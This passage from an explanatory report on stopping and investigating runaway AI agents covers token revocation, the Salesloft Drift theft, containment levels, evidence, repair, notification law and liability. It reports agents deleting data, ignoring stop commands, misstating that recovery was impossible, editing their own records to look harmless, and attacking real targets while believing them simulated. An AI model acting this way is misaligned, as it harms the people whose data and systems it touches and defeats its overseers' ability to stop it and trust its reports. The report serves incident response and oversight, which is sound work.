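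Revocation also interrupts legitimate work. If an agent uses an employee's account, revoking that account's sessions signs the employee out too. Other Microsoft features may depend on a disabled agent identity, and Microsoft warns that they can fail silently and cause a surge in help desk calls. Even after an administrator re-enables a user account, SharePoint and Teams typically take about 15 minutes to recognise it, and Exchange takes 35–40 minutes.

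### Blocking the route or freezing the target

A gateway is a checkpoint that forwards an agent's requests to other systems. If a vendor's agent has to pass through the customer's gateway to reach an internal stock database, the customer can close that route immediately, whatever tokens the agent holds. But if the agent also updates records in a cloud-hosted sales system, those requests go directly from the vendor to the sales system's provider, without passing through the customer's firewall.

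A cloud service can make a similar check on the address a request comes from. In Insinuator's tests, services enforced location policies immediately every time. This helps against a thief who uses a stolen token from an unfamiliar address, but a runaway agent usually sends requests from its normal address. Removing the vendor's address from the permitted list is a policy change, which may take up to a day to apply.

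Freezing the target system works even if the customer does not know which credential the agent is using. The wholesaler whose agent was merging customer records could make its sales database read-only. The agent could no longer change anything there, but the sales staff could not enter orders either. Queued requests may go through once the database accepts changes again, so the wholesaler would need to clear the queue first. A freeze is most attractive when the agent is damaging data that would be slow or impossible to restore, or when nobody can identify the agent.

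The vendor can reach parts of the agent that the customer can't, such as its internal queue, its sub-agents on the vendor's servers and any credentials stored there, but it may also be the slowest to act. PocketOS knew whom to contact, yet still waited two days for Railway to recover its data. Unless the contract gives the customer a right to urgent help, stopping the agent through the vendor depends on whoever answers the vendor's support line.

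### The Salesloft Drift cut-off

The best-documented case of cutting off a third-party AI integration across many customers followed an attack rather than a runaway. In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy data from companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. SC Media reported that more than 700 organisations were affected.

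The theft began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's security teams (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Customers therefore did not have to find and cancel their own tokens, which would have taken far longer across hundreds of companies.

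The revocation still came 12 days after the first known theft, too late to save any of the data stolen from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The Record reports that the thieves copied Cloudflare's data between 12 and 17 August, and that Salesforce and Salesloft notified the company on 23 August. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its API tokens, which it replaced. Revoking Drift's tokens could not have disabled these, because Cloudflare had issued them for its own services.

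The first cut-off was also too narrow. Drift connected to other services besides Salesforce, and on 9 August the attacker had used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this only on 28 August. It revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. Larsen and colleagues told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

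By 27 August, Salesforce had disabled the connection to Drift, and by 28 August it had disabled all integrations with Salesloft's products as a precaution (Salesforce, *Security Advisories*). Companies that used Salesloft for other work lost those connections too. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesloft was taking Drift offline, so the chatbots on its customers' websites stopped working.

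The early warnings gave customers little to act on. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft's 20 August notice asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce to invalidate the old tokens, but did not mention any token theft. Customers who did so promptly would have given Drift a new token before anyone fully understood what was wrong with it. A deployer that restarts a runaway agent before finding the cause takes a similar risk.

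Revoking an agent's tokens stops both a runaway agent and a thief who has copied the tokens, so it is the safer choice when the deployer can't yet tell which one is making the requests. Pausing a runaway agent on the vendor's servers ends further requests even before the token expires, if the pause actually takes effect. Pausing the Drift chatbot would not have stopped the thieves, who had their own copies of its tokens.

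Salesforce's advisories do not give the time between revoking a token and the last successful request. Larsen and colleagues recommended limiting how long Salesforce sessions can last, which would cap the delay if a session stayed open after the revocation. BeyondMachines' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight application tokens after data theft campaign targeting customer Instances* reports that in November 2025 Salesforce again cancelled all active tokens, this time for applications from Gainsight, another software company, after a further suspected attack.

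### What each minute costs

For a runaway that repeats a harmful action, a simple model gives the loss before containment:

Loss = harmful actions per minute × minutes to contain × loss per action

The accounting agent made roughly 15,000 requests, which cost $50,000. Averaged over a full hour, that is 250 requests a minute at about $3.33 each, or $833 a minute. At that rate, an automatic spending limit of $500 would have stopped the agent after 36 seconds and 150 requests. The next table applies the same rate to longer delays.

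| Time to contain | Requests | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds (automatic $500 limit) | 150 | $500 |
| 5 minutes | 1,250 | About $4,200 |
| 15 minutes | 3,750 | $12,500 |
| 60 minutes | 15,000 | $50,000 |
| 90 minutes | 22,500 | $75,000 |

The time to contain an agent includes the time needed to detect the problem and find someone who can act, as well as the time the stop takes to work. If an alarm sounds after 10 minutes, the company takes another 20 to find that person, and the agent's token lasts for a further 60, the agent runs for 90 minutes and the loss is $75,000. If that person could halt the agent on the vendor's servers instead of waiting for the token to expire, the loss would be $25,000. An automatic limit avoids almost all of the loss because it needs neither an alarm nor a decision, provided that the system checks the running total before each request.

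Sub-agents increase the number of actions per minute. If the accounting agent had started nine others that worked at the same speed, the company would have lost $8,330 a minute, and stopping only the first agent would have reduced that by a tenth. The loss per action can also change. A customer may ignore one unwanted email from a supplier but cancel the contract after the fiftieth.

The model doesn't work when a single action does all the damage. Suppose an agent makes one destructive request an hour, each costing $100,000, and the deployer stops it a minute after the first. The formula gives 1/60 of an action and a loss of about $1,700, but the first request has already cost $100,000. The number of harmful actions can't be less than one, because the time is measured from the first of them. PocketOS's loss also came from a single request.

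Only measures already in place can help against such an action. Narrower permissions can make it impossible. Required approval gives a person a chance to refuse it, although people often approve dangerous requests. In August 2025, Salesforce began requiring human confirmation before its Agentforce agents carried out certain standard actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce made the change to guard against prompt injection, but confirmation can also catch mistakes that no attacker caused.

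With an undo period, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, a customer who responds in time can still reverse an agent's action. The delay does not help once an email has reached a competitor or a recipient has spent a payment.

### Stopping at once or by degrees

Stopping an agent immediately can cause damage of its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that has bought one asset and is about to make a second trade to protect the bank against a fall in its price. If the bank stops the agent between the two trades, it is left with the full risk. Their framework, MI9, therefore has four levels of containment:

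1. The agent continues under closer monitoring, and a person has to approve its high-risk decisions.
2. The agent finishes its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses access to certain tools, or keeps them only for reading.
4. The agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results, so that its actions have no outside effect.

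A scoring system sets the level based on the type of violation and the agent's risk rating. If an agent has started sub-agents, MI9 can restrict them too, so that they don't continue work their parent is no longer allowed to do. Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that the other levels fail to contain.

This approach gives the deployer more choice, but the agent can do more harm while someone chooses a level. It is also hard to apply to a vendor-hosted agent, because a customer usually can't interrupt the agent's planning or replace its tools with simulated ones unless the vendor has built those controls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that closed interfaces would leave gaps in what their system can observe. A customer can often approximate the third level by reducing the agent's permissions, though the change may not take effect until the current token expires.

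The evidence for MI9's containment comes from the same simulations as its detection rate. Even in those simulations, MI9 blocked only about 58% of attempted violations as they happened, compared with 12% and 2% for two simpler monitoring systems.

Nakash recommends cutting off access immediately by default if the agent is exposing sensitive data, sharing files outside the company or making privileged changes, or if its actions are still spreading. A decision to wait should have a time limit, and the person in charge should record the decision.

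Under the loss model, waiting makes sense only if the agent would do less damage in the extra time than an abrupt stop would. Immediate shutdown was clearly better for the accounting agent, because giving it ten minutes to finish would have cost another $8,330, while stopping it abruptly would have left some ledger records for a person to reconcile. A bank might reasonably give the trading agent a few seconds to make the protective trade, if that trade was not itself the problem.

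Most business agents are closer to the accounting agent than to the trading agent, so immediate shutdown is a reasonable default. A deployer can list the exceptions in advance and write down how to stop and restart each one safely. For an agent that pays suppliers, the instructions might be to stop new payments, check with the bank which earlier payments went through, and only then restart the agent. Otherwise it may begin its list again and pay some suppliers twice.

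### Who may order a stop

The person who notices a runaway agent outside working hours may not have the permissions to stop it. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, important governance actions require an AI Administrator or a Global Administrator. Disabling an agent's identity in Entra's admin center requires at least an Agent ID Administrator. Stopping a published Foundry agent requires the Foundry Owner role for that agent. An AI Administrator without existing rights over the resource can't grant themselves that role, so they have to find the agent's owner or a Global Administrator.

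Microsoft also gives some power to the people responsible for an individual agent. An agent's owner handles its technical administration, while its sponsor is accountable for its purpose. According to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, a sponsor can't re-enable a disabled agent without help from an owner or an administrator. It makes sense for an agent to be harder to restart than to stop, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

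An administrator who has permission to stop an agent may not have the authority to decide when to stop it. Microsoft's guidance for Foundry tells administrators to stop an agent first and notify its owners afterwards if there is an active security threat or policy violation. If the only problem is unexpected resource use or spending, they should notify the owners first and consider stopping the agent only if the costs are critical and the owners do not respond. Notifying owners first protects useful agents from being stopped hastily, but it is too slow when an agent is caught in a fast loop. At the accounting agent's rate, waiting 30 minutes for an owner to reply would cost $25,000.

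A deployer can agree beforehand on thresholds for stopping an agent. For example, anyone on the night shift could have authority to stop an agent that has spent more than $500 above its budget, deleted production data or contacted outsiders unexpectedly. Restarting it could require the owner's agreement the next morning. The rule should also protect an employee who stops an agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong, or people will hesitate to act.

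Nakash recommends treating any unintended action by an AI system on company data as a security incident until someone shows otherwise. If staff report it as a product fault, the report may wait in a queue while the agent still has access. He wants someone from the security team in charge, because the agent's owner may just be the employee who once clicked "Allow", and that person may be away. A named person should be available outside business hours to decide whether to observe the agent or revoke its access.

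Nakash's checklist for the first 15 minutes puts saving several records, including the agent's permissions and screenshots of its recent activity, before revoking its access. An agent in a fast loop could do more damage during that time, and Nakash says to collect evidence first only if doing so does not materially increase the risk. With two people, one can save the records while the other cuts off access.

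A deployer can learn its time to contain reliably only by rehearsing. It can set up a test agent with the same kind of identity and connections as a real one. The agent writes a harmless entry to a test record every ten seconds, and the person on call has to stop it without help from its builder. The time from the first entry to the last accepted one includes detecting the problem, deciding to stop the agent and any delay in revoking its access. The team can also check whether queued jobs or sub-agents kept running, and whether the agent restarted cleanly.

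The deployer should repeat the drill for each platform, because a result for SharePoint doesn't apply to a payment service with its own API key. Some drills should take place at night or during a holiday, when the usual administrator is away. If stopping the agent takes 40 minutes in a drill and the agent can spend $800 a minute, the deployer could lose $32,000, so it can set the automatic limit with that loss in mind.

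## Evidence, repair and notification after the stop

Stopping an agent can destroy the best evidence of why it went wrong. At each step, the model works from a context, the text the agent has assembled from instructions, messages, file contents and the results of earlier steps. If an administrator ends the process, that text may disappear. The target system's log might still record that the agent emptied a shared folder at 14:02, but not that it had just read an old email asking a colleague to clear the folder out.

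### Stopping without losing the record

AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for the first four hours of an incident, ranks ways to stop an agent by how much evidence each destroys. Under the playbook, responders first revoke the agent's access at the services it uses, so that those services refuse its requests while the agent keeps running with its context intact. If that fails, they can disconnect the agent from the network or freeze its process, which preserves the contents of its memory. Killing the process is the last resort. The playbook draws on public accounts of incidents, and its publisher says it is not yet proven in practice.

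With a vendor-hosted agent, a customer can usually take only the first of these steps, revoking access, and this gradually changes the evidence. An agent whose requests are refused may spend the next hour trying other routes, and each attempt adds text to its context. When the context is full, many agents replace older material with a summary (compaction), which may remove the passage that set off the incident. Immediately after revoking access, the customer should therefore ask the vendor to freeze or export the run.

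AI Investigations cites a case in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, kept deleting items from an inbox despite repeated commands to stop, until its operator killed the process at the machine. The central question is what role compaction played. The accepted explanation is the operator's own reconstruction.

### What to save, and who holds it

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, gave it tasks, and compared copies of the disk before and after each one to see what records it left. Messages, tool calls and results survived in transcript files, and a "deleted" session was only renamed. Other records were short-lived, and OpenClaw never stored the complete context it had sent to the model. An investigator can therefore approximate that context but can't recover it exactly.

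The table combines their findings with the playbook's advice and lists the records roughly in order of how soon each can disappear. The OpenClaw figures apply to one version of one product, so a deployer needs to ask its own vendor for equivalent figures.

| Record | How soon it can disappear | Who holds it when a vendor runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context and working memory | When the process ends or the agent compacts its context | The vendor |
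| List of sub-agents and their tasks | 60 minutes after their creation, by OpenClaw's default | The vendor |
| Runtime logs | 24 hours in OpenClaw | The vendor |
| Deleted items in the target system | 48 hours for a Railway volume; about 30 days for an email trash folder | The platform operator; the deployer can often restore them |
| Staff recollections | Days | The deployer and the vendor |
| Logs of requests to the model | Sometimes 30 days or less | The model provider |
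| Transcripts, memory files and settings | Until someone edits or deletes them | The vendor; the deployer may be able to export some |
| Sent emails and published posts | Until someone removes them | The sending service and the recipients |

A customer usually can't save the context, the sub-agent records or the vendor's hidden instructions by itself. AI Investigations recommends sending a preservation request the same day, naming the account and time window and asking for longer retention. The request should also ask for the exact model version, because providers can update models without notice. Even the vendor may not have the model's full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found that an agent can record only what the model provider returns, which for current flagship models is a summary of the reasoning.

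A saved record also has to contain the right details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a rule had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent had changed the text, and that a person had then approved it. The log therefore doesn't show whether the agent followed the procedure or worked around the block. If a policy depends on a detail the system never records, such as who approved an action, other entries cannot establish whether the agent complied.

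Someone may also have altered the record. Nian and colleagues recommend linking log entries with cryptographic fingerprints, so that changing one entry breaks the links after it, or signing entries so that an outsider can verify them. In their tests, checking each action and writing a protected record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But these methods can't reveal an event the vendor never logged.

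An agent can also tamper with evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler therefore advised companies in August 2026 to consider whether an agent needs write access to systems that investigators may later rely on. It suggested choosing one important workflow and checking whether the records alone show the agent's instructions, model, credentials, outside contacts and approvals. It also suggested checking which of those records would still exist after 90 days.

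Investigators who plan to use AI to read a long trace should test it on sample logs beforehand. Bloch reports in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* that commercial models refused to analyse the evidence of the Hugging Face intrusion because their safeguards treated the queries as requests for hacking help. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model on its own servers.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

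Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had not read Railway's documentation. A complete transcript would confirm or refute both statements, because it would contain the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The agent also claimed to have guessed that only staging would be affected, which a list of commands can't confirm. The model may have made that assumption before the deletion, or it may have produced the statement afterwards as a plausible answer to Crane's question.

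The confession still influenced how people understood the incident. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* described the confession as an almost minute-by-minute log, but the text Crane published contains no times and consists mainly of admissions.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of how investigators reconstruct agents' actions, distinguishes tool logs, which can establish what an agent submitted and what came back, from the agent's explanations, which establish only what it said. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, and that they may offer coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to try to please the user. AI Investigations notes that Replit's agent also got a fact wrong when it said a rollback was impossible, so a user who believed it might have given up on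 recoverable data.

Self-explanations contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. They helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal general tendencies, but an investigator needs the cause of one particular action.

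Anthropic's investigation relied too heavily on statements from its models. On 30 July 2026, the company reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic ran follow-up tests on Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. It reopened the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged that they might in 13% of answers, and in 27% when testers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the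 model had clearly drawn that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of actions.

Anthropic learned more by changing the evidence the model saw than by asking it questions. It returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs. It abandoned its original route only after a message stated outright that the server was live on the public internet. Anthropic nevertheless trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

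Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That*, used a similar method on a model that sometimes added warnings to a funding email after discovering that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the share of runs with warnings from 65% to 35%. This was the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often.

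A deployer can run a small version of this experiment. In a case like PocketOS's, it could build a copy of the staging environment with a dummy volume and a harmless token, then run the same task 50 times with the wrong login detail and 50 times with the right one. If the agent tries to delete the volume only when the login detail is wrong, the login error is probably part of the cause. The deployer needs many runs because identical requests can lead to different actions, and the result may mislead if the vendor has since changed the model.

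AI Investigations advises against questioning the agent at the start, because its answer can contaminate the record and people's memories. Staff should write their own accounts first, preferably before reading the agent's. An investigator can question a copy of the session later and keep the original untouched.

### Finding and repairing the effects

Repair starts with a list of everything the agent changed, sent, bought or created. The list should come from the logs of the systems the agent could access, not from its own summary. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), an article by a company that sells AI governance software, points out that compiling the list takes much longer than revoking a credential. An agent may have carried out thousands of operations across several systems, some of them logged under an employee's name. The list should include things that outlast the agent's process,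 such as scheduled tasks, new accounts and keys, and software it has deployed.

The deployer can then sort the effects by what it can do about them. Some are reversible. If an agent merged two customers' records and the database kept the originals, a technician can separate them. Others are compensable, meaning the deployer can't undo them but can make up for them, for example by refunding a duplicate charge or correcting a false statement. Disclosure is usually irreversible, because a recipient who agrees to delete a price list may still remember it. An effect can change category over time, as when a payment clears or a trash folder empties, so the deployer should deal first with whatever will soon become irreversible.

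Restoring a backup can cause further losses. Suppose an agent corrupts 200 orders at noon and the company restores the previous night's copy at 17:00. The company recovers the 200 orders but loses everything its staff entered that day. Repairing only the damaged records avoids this, if the log identifies them. PocketOS probably faced a related problem when Railway recovered its data. Its customers had spent the weekend working in a three-month-old copy, and their new entries would not have been in the recovered database.

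Bad information can also survive in the agent's memory. Suppose an agent saves the note "login errors in staging: delete the volume and start again", then turns it into a standard procedure and shares that with a sub-agent. Deleting the note does not remove the procedure or the sub-agent's copy. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files and can also build a searchable index of them, so a repair has to cover both. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers, mainly on agents that update their own memory or tools, and found little evidence on how to repair such derived copies. They also warn that blocking a harmful action does not show that its cause is gone. The customer of a hosted agent should ask the vendor which memories, procedures and indexes the run changed, and test the agent again after the cleanup.

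### Automated response with AIR

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system in which the agent responds to its own incidents. People write rules, each with a trigger, a check and a remedy. In one example, the trigger is any use of the tool that runs Python code. After each use, the agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and ends the task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

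Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents that write code, act in a simulated home or use a web browser, all running on GPT-5. The table gives totals across their risk categories.

| | Code | Simulated home | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Repaired | 122 of 122 in the repairable categories | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Average time to check | 7 seconds | 9 seconds | 12 seconds |
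| Average time to contain and repair | 11 seconds | 22 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Incidents in three successive rounds | 54, 6, 0 | 67, 5, 2 | 8, 1, 0 |

The repair rate for code agents looks perfect because Xiao and colleagues did not score repair in 18 of the 25 categories, which contained 445 of the 567 incidents. They considered repair inapplicable in those categories, which include file deletion. AIR checks for an incident after the action, so the first time it encountered a case like PocketOS's, it would detect the deletion too late to prevent it.

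The figures for repeat incidents are encouraging, but the agents attempted the same tasks in each round, so the results show only that AIR's new rules can block familiar mistakes. The team also wrote the rules for the main tests from descriptions of the risks the agents would face. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for code agents and 89% for browser agents. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but it made those tasks take 40–44% longer.

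Specific remedies clearly help. When the team removed them and let the agent devise its own repair, success fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. A deployer that uses such a system should make it copy the evidence before the agent changes anything, because deleting an exposed file also deletes part of the record.

A customer using a vendor's closed agent can't install AIR without the vendor's help. AIR needs access to the agent's loop after each tool call and before each new step, and normally only the vendor can provide it. A customer that builds its own agent on an open framework could add that access itself. If a hosted agent has to use the customer's gateway, the customer could run similar checks and repairs there with separate software. That software could block forbidden requests but not forbidden plans, because it would have access only to the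 agent's requests.

### Returning the agent to service

Before restarting an agent, the deployer should be able to confirm that:

- it has saved the evidence and finished listing the effects
- it has an explanation that the records or repeated tests support, or has removed the access that made the harm possible
- the target system refuses the harmful action when someone attempts it with the agent's new credentials
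- no old tokens, queued jobs, scheduled tasks or harmful memories remain
- a named person can stop the agent, and has tested the stop

A few successful test runs are weak evidence that a repair worked. If an agent causes harm in one run out of 500, an unrepaired version has a 96% chance of completing 20 runs without a problem. It would take about 1,500 clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 500. For a rare and serious failure, restricting the agent's permissions so that it cannot take the action gives much stronger assurance than a test period.

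A new written instruction is even weaker. Anthropic added a reminder of the permitted scope to the Mythos 5 transcript near its harmful actions. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was at the end of the transcript, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A deployer can reasonably restart the agent with read-only access or human approval for each change, then restore permissions one at a time.

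### Who must notify whom

A runaway can trigger a legal duty to notify even when no attacker is involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes accidental loss, alteration or disclosure. The deployer is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is usually the "processor", which handles the data for the deployer.

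Financial firms in the EU have also had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-P covers brokers, investment companies, registered investment advisers and transfer agents. The compliance dates for its amended version are December 2025 for larger firms and June 2026 for smaller ones. Banks fall under separate US rules.

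| Rule | Who notifies whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor to controller | Without undue delay after becoming aware |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller to the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller to the people concerned, if the risk to them is likely to be high | Without undue delay |
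| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firm to its supervisor, for a major incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; an update within 72 hours of the first notice; a final report within a month of the latest update |
| Regulation S-P | Service provider to the firm, for a breach of a customer information system the provider maintains | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
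| Regulation S-P | Firm to affected customers, unless it finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely | Within 30 days of becoming aware |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system to its provider, then to the authorities, for a serious incident | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to the authorities, for a serious incident | Within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

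In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for notifying authorities of a breach to 96 hours and requiring that notice only for high-risk breaches. The deadline remains 72 hours unless the EU adopts the change.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Playbooks written before the amendment, including *First Hours*, may still give August 2026 as the starting date. Once the duties apply, Article 73 will require a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 26 will require deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

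These rules leave gaps. If an agent corrupts a deployer's stock records but affects no personal data, the vendor's duty to report it will often depend on the contract's notice clause. A supplier whose website the agent disrupted may have no right under these rules to hear about it. The UK AI Security Institute told GitHub about its agent's activity before publishing its report. GitHub suspended the agent's account and worked with the institute to notify affected users. Lowenstein Sandler notes that other organisations may have no comparable process. A useful notice to an outsider would identify the account the agent used and the times of its actions, so that the recipient can search its own logs, and give a contact for questions.

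### A worked example: statements sent to the wrong clients

Suppose a Dutch bank uses a vendor-hosted agent to email account statements. On Thursday 14 January 2027, the agent shifts a list by one row and sends 1,200 clients somebody else's statement. Some of these clients are customers of the bank's US brokerage subsidiary.

| Time | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 09:00 | The agent sends the emails | The bank's notification clocks have not started |
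| Thursday 10:30 | The vendor's staff confirm the error | The vendor must tell the bank without undue delay |
| Thursday 14:00 | A client phones the bank about a stranger's statement | The bank must investigate promptly |
| Thursday 15:00 | The bank confirms the disclosure | GDPR notice is due by Sunday 15:00; DORA's 24-hour limit ends on Friday at 15:00 |
| Thursday 18:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | The first DORA notice is now due by 22:00 |
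| Thursday 21:00 | The bank sends that notice | The DORA update is due by Sunday 21:00 |
| Friday 09:00 | The bank tells its US subsidiary | Regulation S-P notice to customers is due by Sunday 14 February |
| Friday 10:00 | The vendor tells the bank | The bank's existing deadlines do not move |

Under the European Data Protection Board's GDPR guidance, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that the breach has compromised personal data. That supports counting from 15:00, though a cautious bank would count from the phone call at 14:00. If no client had phoned, the bank would normally have become aware when the vendor notified it on Friday, and its GDPR deadline would have been Monday at 10:00. The vendor would still have to justify waiting almost a day to tell the bank.

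The DORA deadlines apply only if the incident is major. Without a malicious break-in, an incident is major only if it affects a critical service and meets at least two further thresholds. The example assumes that the statements support the bank's authorised payment services, that the incident affects clients in more than one EU country, and that the loss of confidentiality impairs the bank's ability to meet its regulatory duties. If the bank decided that the incident was not major, the GDPR deadline would still apply. The weekend doesn't extend either Sunday deadline for a bank.

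No AI Act reporting deadline applies, because the high-risk duties are not yet in force in January 2027. Even after they take effect, an agent that only emails statements would probably not count as high-risk.

The bank would probably also have to tell the 1,200 clients without undue delay, since a statement can reveal a person's salary, debts and medical payments. Because the list shifted by one row, most of these clients received someone else's statement and had their own sent to another client. The same message can explain the disclosure and ask them to delete the statement they received. If the agent had sent links to a secure portal instead of attachments, the bank could have disabled the links and checked the portal's log to see which statements people had opened.

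## What the law says about who is liable

Suppose a California hotel asks a vendor-hosted agent to rebook its guests' airport taxis after a flight delay. The taxi company has no cars left, so the agent exploits a flaw in the company's booking site, cancels 40 other customers' rides and gives the cars to the hotel's guests. It then deletes the hotel's own reservation list while clearing up old files.

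The taxi company, which neither bought nor used the agent, could sue the hotel or the vendor, and the hotel could sue the vendor. A court might decide these claims differently, so the hotel could have to compensate the taxi company and recover nothing from the vendor.

Apart from contract, claimants mostly rely on four grounds.

| Ground | What the claimant has to show | Where the agent's autonomy makes proof hard |
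|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The agent's statement or order counts as the company's own | Rarely, unless the other side knew that the agent was malfunctioning |
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a loss that courts compensate | Nobody chose the harmful step, so the claimant has to find a careless decision behind it and show that such harm was foreseeable |
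| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused a type of damage that the rules cover | The agent may act differently when someone repeats the task, so the claimant may be unable to reproduce the fault |
| Consumer protection | A company misled its customers or treated them unfairly | Less often, because the claim is about the company's promises and safeguards |

The legal sources on liability for runaway agents carry different weight. Statutes are binding, while a court ruling settles one dispute and may bind lower courts. A regulator's speech only indicates which cases the agency might bring, and most of what lawyers have written on the subject is opinion.

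### The outsider against the deployer

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but Air Canada did not accept claims after travel. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

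Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless and misleading statement by someone who owes a duty of care, and a loss from reasonably relying on it. The decision therefore does not make companies automatically liable for everything their software does. Rivers did not examine how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada had provided no information about it, but he still found that the airline had been careless. Air Canada also failed to produce evidence about the correct fare, and he assumed that this evidence would not have helped its case. A tribunal could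 make the same assumption about a deployer that cannot produce its agent's records.

The tribunal handles claims of up to $5,000, as Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me* notes, and its decisions do not bind courts. Its reasoning would extend easily to an agent that emails customers a false offer, but it would not help the taxi company much, because the company didn't rely on anything the hotel told it.

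Statutes are clearer about orders and contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, has been adopted by 49 US states. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond without a person's review. Such agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. The hotel would therefore probably owe the fares for the rides its agent booked. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

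The model law's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, also treats a program as its user's instrument, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

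A deployer can sometimes escape an absurd order under the ordinary contract rules on mistake. If the agent ordered 4,000 taxis for 40 guests, a taxi company that must have noticed the error probably could not insist on payment. But these rules concern whether a contract exists, so they provide no compensation for the 40 rides the agent cancelled.

For that, the taxi company would probably have to prove negligence. The case would depend on decisions people made before the incident, such as how much access the hotel gave the agent and whether anyone supervised it. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion article by a security company's executive, argues that a "misconfiguration" may be evidence that a company failed in its duty. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable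 and blame inadequate safeguards.

Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, so the taxi company would not have to show that the hotel could have predicted the exact sequence of steps. Published incidents make foreseeability easier to prove. For example, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had worked around restrictions on real websites during ordinary tasks, which makes it harder for a deployer to claim that nobody could have expected such behavior.

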